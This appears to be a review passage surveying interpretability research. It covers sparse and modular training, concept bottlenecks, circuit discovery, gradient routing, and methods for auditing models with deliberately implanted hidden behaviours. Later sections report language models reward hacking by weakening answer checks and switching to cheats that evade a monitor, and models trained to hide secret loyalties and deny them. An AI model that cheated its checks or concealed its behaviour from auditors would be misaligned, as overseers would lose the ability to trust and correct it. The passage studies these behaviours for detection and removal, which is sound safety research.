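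When a network is divided into modules that are not assigned jobs, training determines what each one does. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) studied this with artificial tasks built from several rules, where each module could ideally handle one rule. It measured collapse, in which some modules go unused, and specialization, which is how far the modules divide the rules among themselves. Specialization greatly improved performance when a task had many rules but helped little when it had few, so training on tasks with few rules does little to favour a clear division of labour.

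Mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE have since made modules common in language models. Their developers do not usually assign a job to each expert, so researchers can see from the architecture which experts were active for a token, but not what those experts did.

Brain-inspired modular training, a method by Liu and colleagues, encourages modules to form without specifying them. It gives every neuron a position in space and changes training in three ways:

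1. A penalty on the size of all weights pushes unneeded connections towards zero.
2. A second penalty grows with the length of a connection, so strong connections tend to be short.
3. From time to time, neurons in the same layer swap places if this makes their connections shorter.

Neurons that work together should end up close to each other. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether this helps automated searches for circuits. Nainani trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, using different combinations of the three changes. To find a circuit that detects closed loops, Nainani patched single neurons from pictures of an 8 into runs on a 3, and from a 6 into runs on a 5, and kept the neurons with the largest effect. Nainani reports that searches found better and sparser circuits,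 and found them faster, in networks trained with the full method.

The experiment is a weak test of modularity. The search patches neurons one at a time and ignores their positions, so placing related neurons side by side can help it only through changes in the weights, such as fewer strong connections. The study also appears to have trained only one network for each method, so its 50 repeated measurements varied only the images. Finally, nobody knew whether the networks had a circuit for loops or, if they did, what it was.

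### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Researchers have recently added concept bottlenecks to general-purpose language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. They inserted a concept module, which holds about 4% of the parameters, between the transformer layers and the final matrix that produces the logits.

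No list of concepts existed for text on this scale, so they built one. Their system extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an automatic annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens, assigning concepts to passages instead of single words. The meaning of each concept therefore depends on how the annotator interpreted its name.

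The training optimizes interpretability alongside language modelling. Earlier generative models with concept bottlenecks, on which this design builds, combined three losses:

- A prediction loss rewards correct outputs.
- A concept loss matches the concept scores to their labels.
- An orthogonality loss keeps an additional, unlabelled channel distinct from the named concepts.

The unlabelled channel is there because no list of concepts can cover everything a language model needs. Steerling-8B also separates known from unknown concepts, and some of its prediction passes through a residual outside both. Each logit is a sum:

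logit = contributions of named concepts + contribution of unlabelled concepts + residual

For example, a logit of 6.0 for "insulin" might consist of 3.5 from a concept for diabetes, 1.0 from other named concepts and 1.5 from the remaining two terms. Each concept is a direction that the model uses to compute its output, so a developer can strengthen or weaken a concept by editing that concept's contribution.

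To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models with and without it, using amounts of compute that spanned three orders of magnitude. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through them. Steerling-8B, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because that gap also reflects the difference in compute, the controlled comparison is better evidence of the module's effect. It suggests that named concepts can be added with little loss of performance, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

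The guarantee covers only the last step of the computation. The sum is exact by construction, so a researcher can see how much the diabetes concept contributed to "insulin". But the sum would be equally exact if the concept had the wrong name. An ordinary transformer's final residual stream is also an exact sum over its components. Steerling-8B adds names to the terms, and experiments are needed to check whether those names are right.

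The decomposition also doesn't explain how the model identified diabetes as relevant. That computation happens in the transformer layers before the concept module. Those layers contain most of the parameters, and researchers would still need patching or similar methods to find a circuit in them. Leakage is also possible, because a continuous concept score can carry information that its label doesn't describe. Researchers could check for leakage by training two copies of the model from different seeds and connecting one copy's concept scores to the other's output stage, as Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did with their much smaller models.

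## Can a model be trained so that its circuits are small and readable?

The named concepts in Steerling-8B don't explain its transformer layers, but training can shape those layers too. Developers can remove most of the connections, so that every mechanism has to use only a few, or choose in advance which part of the network will learn a capability.

### Superposition

Superposition, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, works by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

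A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction. If only A is active, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting negative readings to zero removes the errors. If A and B are both active, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

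To read a feature that is spread across several neurons, the network needs connections to those neurons. If each neuron can have only a few connections, training more strongly favors keeping each feature in one place.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to be kept.

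Their circuits are much finer-grained than circuits whose nodes are attention heads. Each node is a single neuron or channel (one number in the vectors of an attention head or the residual stream), and each edge is one nonzero weight.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches while the weights stayed fixed. This training minimizes

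task loss + penalty × number of nodes switched on

A node that is switched off outputs its average over the training data. A small change in a switch's setting usually has no effect, so the switch has no useful gradient, and the researchers replaced it with a smooth curve when computing the error signal. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

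Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

### A circuit for closing strings

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with a double quote, and the same is true of single quotes. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit in four steps:

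1. The two kinds of opening quote write to different channels of the residual stream.
2. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for either kind of quote. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last position is always positive, so it attends to the opening quote and ignores the text in between.
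4. The head copies the type of quote to the last position, which raises the logit of the matching closing quote.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, a nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens would get two closing brackets because its average is 0.2. A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens would average 0.1 and get one closing bracket.

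This account predicts two mistakes. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should treat it as flat. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested. The full model made both mistakes, and lengthening the list also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

This description simplifies the bracket circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out another 59 neurons and channels with 1,217 connections. The researchers could only partly explain how the model does a third task, tracking whether a variable is a set or a string. They chose these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

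### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. This trade-off improves in larger models, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the best dense ones, and OpenAI says there is "no guarantee" that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

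One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its internal states and those of the dense model before every attention and MLP layer. The training objective also pushed mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, to match the dense model's output.

They then changed a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, aimed at the choice between a colon and a new line, had a weaker effect. The experiment shows that a readable channel can help researchers control a dense model, at least on two simple tasks, but not that the two models use the same circuit.

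### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

A replication in February 2026 used sparse and dense models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, with a weaker advantage on the third. But four tests suggested that the pruned circuits can misrepresent what the models do.

The first test used a nonsense task. In the real task, the model reads a clause about someone, such as Rita, and continues with "she" or "he". The nonsense task instead required "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Training on stories does not reward this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that implemented it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes. A search over enough combinations of nodes can therefore produce a circuit for a behaviour the model does not have.

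The second test compared attention patterns. One head attends strongly from the last word to the name in the full model, but equally to every word in the pruned circuit. The circuit works only because the head's remaining value channels respond almost exclusively to names. The third test found nodes that carried different information after pruning. In one circuit, a node indicated the first person's gender at the end of the sentence, which it did not do in the full model.

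The fourth test checked whether the circuits generalize as the model does. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him". The two people in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in such cases, so it was evidently not relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that was almost always wrong in these cases.

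The replication replaced the values of pruned nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used each node's average value. Using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but with averages even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. The tests are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training, since a better search might find faithful circuits in the same models.

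A researcher who works on splitting networks into components replied that similar problems occur in that work. When a search switches off everything outside a circuit at once, it can select a circuit for which the errors from removing the outside nodes happen to cancel. The proposed remedy is to switch off many different subsets of the outside nodes, chosen at random or to cause the most damage. A faithful circuit should work whichever subset is switched off. However, the search for damaging subsets needs limits, because it can break even faithful circuits by exploiting random noise.

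Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The bracket circuit has stronger support because it correctly predicted new mistakes in the unpruned model. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models depends on pruning alone. A stricter search would enlarge the circuits in both, and might enlarge one set more than the other.

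### Testing single weights on ordinary text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without pruning the model. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

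To test a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the description applied:

recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

They also restored the weight only where its description did not apply. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the rise is only 0.0001 with the weight restored where the description applies, and 0.0009 with it restored everywhere else, the description accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. A weight passed if its description accounted for at least 75% of its effect in both tests and applied to no more than half of the text.

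The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on new text. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten separate samples. The story models come from the replication.

| Model | Passed on one sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

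The two story models give the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training text. Part of the gap arises because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one usually has little effect to describe. This hinders a researcher who studies individual weights, but it doesn't show that the dense model's computation is harder to describe in other units.

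The study resolves one concern raised by the replication, because its descriptions have to hold across the whole range of training text, not just on a chosen task. However, it shows when a weight matters but not what it computes, so it cannot confirm any circuit. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed the test. Some of those weights may have roles that depend on meaning or distant context, which these short functions express poorly.

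### Sparse attention in existing models

Training a sparse model from scratch is expensive, so Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with finished models. They left the weights dense and limited how often one position in the text can attend to another. Each such link in each head gets a gate that opens with a probability that depends on the query and key. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training then solves

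minimize the expected number of open links, subject to prediction loss ≤ target

Training increases the pressure to close links while the loss is below the target and reduces it when the loss is above. A small model trained this way to add two-digit numbers attends first to the digits to be added and then to the carried digit, if there is one. A model trained the ordinary way spreads the information over all positions.

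GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The targets allowed a small loss in performance, equivalent to a rise in perplexity of about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo, although Draye and colleagues say that the method does not sacrifice performance.

To compare circuits, the researchers ranked components by patching them one at a time, then added them in order until the circuit explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models' circuits had 5.4 to 97 times fewer links and 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads than those of the non-sparse models. On one copying prompt, the circuit had 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the non-sparse version.

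The drop in links partly results from the training, which left the sparse GPT-2 with about 450 times fewer links overall. The drop in heads is more informative because the number of available heads did not change, but it doesn't prove that the dense model lacked a small circuit. Ranking heads individually works poorly when some heads can compensate for others, so sparse attention may have made a compact circuit easier to find with a simple method.

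### Circuit Condensation

Sparse attention simplifies a model without regard to any particular behaviour. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) introduces a method that concentrates one chosen behaviour. The method also removes a different kind of connection. Its edges run between heads, MLPs and the output, regardless of which positions in the text exchange information. GPT-2 small has 2,041 of these edges and Qwen3-4B has 43,993.

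The method needs pairs of prompts with different right answers, like the clean and corrupted prompts used in patching. A removed edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. Starting with the full model and a new low-rank adapter, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by a fast gradient-based estimate of their effect.
2. Remove the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Train the adapter, with the original weights frozen, so that the reduced network matches the original model's output probabilities.
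4. Accept the cut if accuracy on the task is at most 5 percentage points below the full network's and perplexity on other text rises by at most 5%. Otherwise, restore the previous state and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

The adapter learns from the original model's probabilities instead of the correct answers, because training on the answers could teach it a new way to solve the task through the remaining edges.

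Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in each of eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than those from the strongest existing search in 30 of the 32 settings, by 8.1 times on average and by up to 316 times. Running the same algorithm without training the adapter produced larger circuits than the condensed ones in 29 of the 32 settings, by 7.4 times on average, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights.

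The size of the reduction depended strongly on the behaviour. The last three columns give the network's median accuracy with all its edges, with only the circuit removed, and with the same number of random edges removed. Agreement means choosing a verb that matches its subject when another noun comes between them. In the docstring task, the model completes the documentation of a Python function.

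| Behaviour | Average reduction | All edges | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 17.7 times | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Repeated sequences | 18.2 times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Agreement | 5.1 times | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Docstrings | 2.7 times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Small circuits allow tests that would otherwise take too long. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, which is few enough to test every one. Of the 19 circuits small enough for this test, 11 contained no smaller circuit that worked.

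### Does a condensed circuit describe the original model?

Senthil Kumar gives several reasons to think it does. The condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples across runs. In most settings where the comparison was possible, it also predicted the original model's mistakes better than an equally large circuit found without training. In GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit for indirect object identification has 24 heads, 17 of which belong to the known 26-head circuit. A comparable circuit from the unchanged model has 61 heads, 25 of them in the known circuit.

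The edges in the condensed circuits were usually important in the original model too. A circuit found in the original weights typically contained all of them, though it was much larger, and including every condensed edge required taking a median of 13% of the full edge ranking. This overlap shows that condensation keeps important connections, but the computation through them may have changed.

The comparison without adapter training suggests that the adapter changed the mechanism. If the condensed circuit's edges had been enough in the original weights, a search of those weights should have been able to find a circuit of similar size, but it usually needed several times as many edges. The adapter probably moves some of the computation into the components that remain. The edge count doesn't measure that computation, since a circuit with three edges can still contain whole MLPs.

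A condensed circuit is therefore best treated as a description of the adapted model and a hypothesis about the original. Developers could deploy the adapted model, but its perplexity on a separate Wikipedia test rose by a median of 9%. They would also have to condense each behaviour they wanted to inspect. After indirect object identification was condensed, later searches found a circuit 16 times smaller for that behaviour, but the circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size.

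### Choosing where a capability is learned

Gradient routing settles the location of a capability before training begins. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block parts of the error signal according to the training example. In its simplest form,

update to a region = mask for this example × ordinary update

where the mask is 1 or 0. If examples about viruses can update only one region, much of what the model learns from them should end up there, and developers can later delete the region.

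This would have little advantage over leaving those examples out of training if developers could label every one. The advantage comes from an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a region has learned something useful about a topic, it also helps with unlabelled examples on that topic, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. When they routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, that entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

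Deleting a region can also harm performance on other text. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to one region. Deleting that region raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The damage was greater on biology only after the model was briefly retrained, first on ordinary text and then on two biology examples. The loss then remained 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

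Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage by training the rest of the network to work without the region. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with one attention head and 64 neurons per layer reserved for biology:

| Training example | Is the biology region active? | What the example updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Yes | Only the biology region |
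| Labelled as another subject | No | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | Yes | The whole network |

With the region deleted, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its biology knowledge, as many as a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. When a standard method was used to suppress the knowledge after training instead, retraining recovered it in only 50 steps. Routing required about 5% more compute to reach a given level of general performance.

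To measure how much leaks into the rest of the network, they tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model. Its training data included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, removing modules gave results close to those of separate models trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With half of the labels missing, removing modules left the model as good on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the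 way through training, while filtering left it as good as one 85% of the way through. Some ability remains in either case, because general text also teaches skills that help with specialist text. They measured prediction loss and did not test whether the separation survives later training, such as instruction tuning.

Routing can also isolate unwanted behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return code that checked the answer, so it could cheat by weakening the check. A monitor detected only one way of cheating. When that one was penalized, the model learned another and used it about 26% of the time.

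Ward and colleagues instead added two adapters and let the flagged examples update only one of them. With both adapters active, the model cheated in the detectable way up to 38% of the time. After they removed the adapter that had learned from the flagged examples, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model's solve rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without this routing, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after they removed the same adapter.

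It is less clear why undetected cheating disappeared. Absorption is one explanation, but training may also have put little pressure on the model to find other ways of cheating once the detectable one worked. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the Spanish region, which supports absorption, but Ward and colleagues did not see such a strong separation in their exploratory tests. They also warn that routing fails if detected and undetected cheating have too little in common, and that deleting the adapter can remove useful skills.

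### Do small circuits tell us about complex behaviour?

The main objection to this work is that researchers may learn little about the behaviour that matters in capable models by studying small circuits for simple tasks. The circuits in these studies all concern the choice of a single next token, which usually follows an obvious rule. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour even if it scales well, and they accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

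The results already show signs of this problem. The string circuit has 9 edges, but the researchers left over a thousand connections out of their description of the next simplest one. Circuit Condensation helped least with docstrings, where the largest circuit kept nearly 2,000 edges. Removing a single randomly chosen edge from that circuit never lowered accuracy by as much as 5 percentage points.

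Some evidence also suggests that simple circuits can teach us about other models. Researchers used a sparse model to predict a mistake on long lists, and dense models made the same mistake, which suggests that both kinds of model average over the text in a similar way. Larger sparse models had smaller circuits at the same level of ability, and sparse attention worked in a 7-billion-parameter model, although the tasks remained simple.

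Ward and colleagues also used gradient routing on a more complex behaviour, cheating on long programming tasks. They trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at such tasks, with labels on only a fifth of the attempts that cheated. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while the model without this training cheated on about 30%. These results come from a single training run. Routing makes it easier to locate a behaviour in a region that developers can remove, but it doesn't make the computation inside that region easier to read.

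Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model, connected by bridges to a dense one, on a narrow but important behaviour such as deception or refusal. Using the resulting circuit to predict new mistakes in the dense model, as they did with brackets, would be much better evidence than finding another small circuit for a simple task.

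## Does the training method change how easily auditors find a hidden behaviour?

Developers who use gradient routing know where in the model to look for a behaviour, but auditors rarely do. They receive a finished model and have to find out whether it does something its users would not expect, such as favouring one country's interests in policy advice. In a white-box audit, they can examine the model's weights and internal states as well as its outputs.

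To test an audit method, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They therefore train a behaviour into a model on purpose and check whether an auditor who has not heard of it can find it. Such a model is a model organism. Most come from narrow fine-tuning, in which researchers briefly train a finished chat model on data about a single behaviour. They have three common ways of doing this:

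- Transcript distillation trains the model to imitate conversations that show the behaviour.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on invented articles and reports that describe or assume the behaviour.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the model favour the one that shows the behaviour.

If narrow fine-tuning leaves marks that a naturally acquired behaviour would not, an audit method can succeed on model organisms by detecting those marks but fail on real models.

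### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such marks in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they computed

trace = average of (state after fine-tuning − state before fine-tuning)

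in the middle layer. They read this vector in two ways. One was to insert it into a prompt that makes the model name whatever the vector represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments". The other was steering, which adds a multiple of the vector to the model's states while it writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model recommended high-growth stocks.

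A GPT-5 agent that saw these results and could send the model five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but did not see the results.

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. All the training documents share a subject, so the model can predict them better by always favouring that subject. This resembles the low-rank adapters that add nearly the same vector to every input. To test this explanation, they reset the component of the model's state along the trace to its value in the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two.

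Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, even 4,000 web texts weakened it clearly, and with 40,000 web texts no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale. But Llama 3.2 1B also absorbed the false facts less well when the data were mixed, so part of the drop in agents' scores may reflect a weaker behaviour. Mixing the data reduced absorption much less in the other two models.

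Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore doubt that narrowly trained organisms are realistic stand-ins for models trained that way. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, also urge caution, but they point out that some deployed models are narrowly trained, for example by customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Audit results on narrow organisms apply more directly to those models.

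### One behaviour, seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used three harmless behaviours to test how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. The table shows how often OLMo 2 1B displayed each behaviour on prompts meant to trigger it. It omits models that the researchers later excluded.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
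|---|---|---|
| Giving false baking advice, such as an oven temperature of 450°F | 3% | 23–31% |
| Favouring Italian dishes when asked about food | 3% | 9–15% |
| Mentioning submarines in answers about the military | 21% | 75–81% |

Six of the seven training methods are versions of the three common ones, each used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the researchers could repeat the model's original preference training after changing or adding less than 2.5% of the answer pairs. The model learns the behaviour along with everything else this stage teaches.

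Training every combination of behaviour and method in both OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B produced 42 models. Another 19 repeat some of these with the data in a different order or from a different source. Training updated every weight in all 61 models, so the results do not depend on low-rank adapters.

The researchers also trained 96 student models, each only on a teacher model's answers. The teacher was either one of the trained models or a model with written instructions to show the behaviour. The teacher and student always had different base models, because a student that shares its teacher's base can pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data.

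A model that mentions submarines constantly is easier to catch than one that rarely does. To control for this, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models for each behaviour displayed it about equally often. Most ended up within six percentage points of the integrated DPO model's rate. On unrelated prompts, they showed the behaviour 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers excluded the document-trained submarine models because a language model could guess the behaviour by reading their ordinary answers.

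The models are only loosely matched on the Italian food behaviour. The OLMo models range from 9.2% to 14.5%, up from 3.0% before training, so the strongest gained nearly twice as much as the weakest. Differences in the strength of this behaviour could still explain some of the differences in detection.

### How the detection methods work

The most general of the four methods is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the model to be examined. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, a vector v from the examined model is added to the oracle's own state h:

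h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer it came from. The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. In others, the oracle had to predict the words before or after a passage from a model's internal states on that passage.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles gave the correct word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. They often gave wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty, and their answers do not reveal the mechanism behind a behaviour.

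Szablewski and colleagues applied all four methods to the difference between a trained model's states and those of an earlier version without the behaviour.

| Method | What it does with the difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Describes it in words, from which a language model guesses the behaviour | Share of guesses judged correct |
| Steering | Adds it while the model writes, and a language model guesses the behaviour from the changed answers | Rating of the guess from 1 to 5 |
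| Logit lens | Converts it directly into word probabilities | Total probability of related words among the top 100 |
| Jacobian lens | Does the same after correcting for differences between layers | Same |

When scoring the two lenses, the judge already knows the behaviour and only has to recognise related words, so a high lens score does not show that an auditor would have guessed the behaviour.

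### Large differences without a stable ranking

Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in students of such models. The rate was lowest for students of DPO teachers, at 5.6%, compared with 21.7% for students of document-trained teachers and 28.9% for students of transcript-trained teachers. All the students learned by the same procedure, so the differences between them must come from their teachers' answers.

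Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easier to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style, which a student's data do not. Another possible reason, based on the overfitting account, is that a student gains less from leaning towards the behaviour all the time if most of its examples lack it. The researchers did not filter the teachers' answers for the behaviour, and the Italian-food teachers show it in only about one answer in eight.

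Distillation does not always hide a behaviour. The behaviour was comparatively easy to find in students whose teachers had only received instructions, although more of it also showed in some of these students' ordinary answers.

Hidden behaviours were also hard to find in integrated DPO models. Oracles identified the behaviour 10.8% of the time on average, and these models had the lowest or second-lowest score for oracles and steering in nearly every comparison. If integrated training is closer to how behaviours arise in practice, results on standard organisms overstate how well these methods work.

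The ranking of training methods varied between behaviours, and the logit-lens scores for the OLMo models show how much it varied. Each score is the best from three layers, and many of the smallest are no higher than noise.

| Training | Baking | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO | 0.07% | 0.88% | 20.8% |
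| Transcripts, mixed data | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | 0.12% | Excluded |
| Documents | 2.4% | 0.04% | Excluded |

The training method that makes a hidden behaviour easiest to detect depends on the behaviour. Document training ranks first for baking but leaves almost no detectable trace for Italian food. Transcript training ranks first for submarines but near the bottom for the other two behaviours. Behaviours trained with integrated DPO are usually among the hardest to detect, but the method ranks first for Italian food. Some rankings also changed between OLMo and Gemma. When the researchers retrained the submarine models on synthetic data, the behaviour was about as strong but generally harder to detect, so the source of the examples also matters.

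Training on the baking data in three different orders gave similar scores for almost every method, which suggests that the differences between methods are not just random variation. But this test used the behaviour that was hardest to detect, so the scores were close to zero and had little room to vary. Nobody has repeated the test with the submarine models, where the methods differ most.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour either. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but they kept the number of fine-tuning documents fixed, while Szablewski and colleagues adjusted training until the mixed models showed the behaviour as often as the others. For baking with DPO, this took 13,504 examples instead of 2,688.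 Szablewski and colleagues also used far fewer documents, at most 1,440 for an OLMo model, and Minder and colleagues had found that smaller training sets leave weaker traces to begin with.

All these scores require an earlier version of the model for comparison. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the transcript-trained submarine model alone, the score fell from 68.7% to about 0.02%. An outside auditor may not have an earlier version, and even a developer may not have one that is known to lack the behaviour.

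Models matched for the strength of a behaviour also differ in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that some training methods had damaged the models' general abilities. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). Because the training method affects both the damage and how easily a behaviour can be read, these correlations don't prove that one causes the other. Still, a hard-to-read organism may be a damaged model rather than a realistic test.

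### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model and more worrying behaviours. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or inventing citations, using low-rank adapters trained on either transcripts or documents. They then trained each copy not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, which showed it only good, unrevealing answers, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalized confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours, two types of training data and two methods of training against confession gave 56 models.

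An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with supervised training against confession, and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO.

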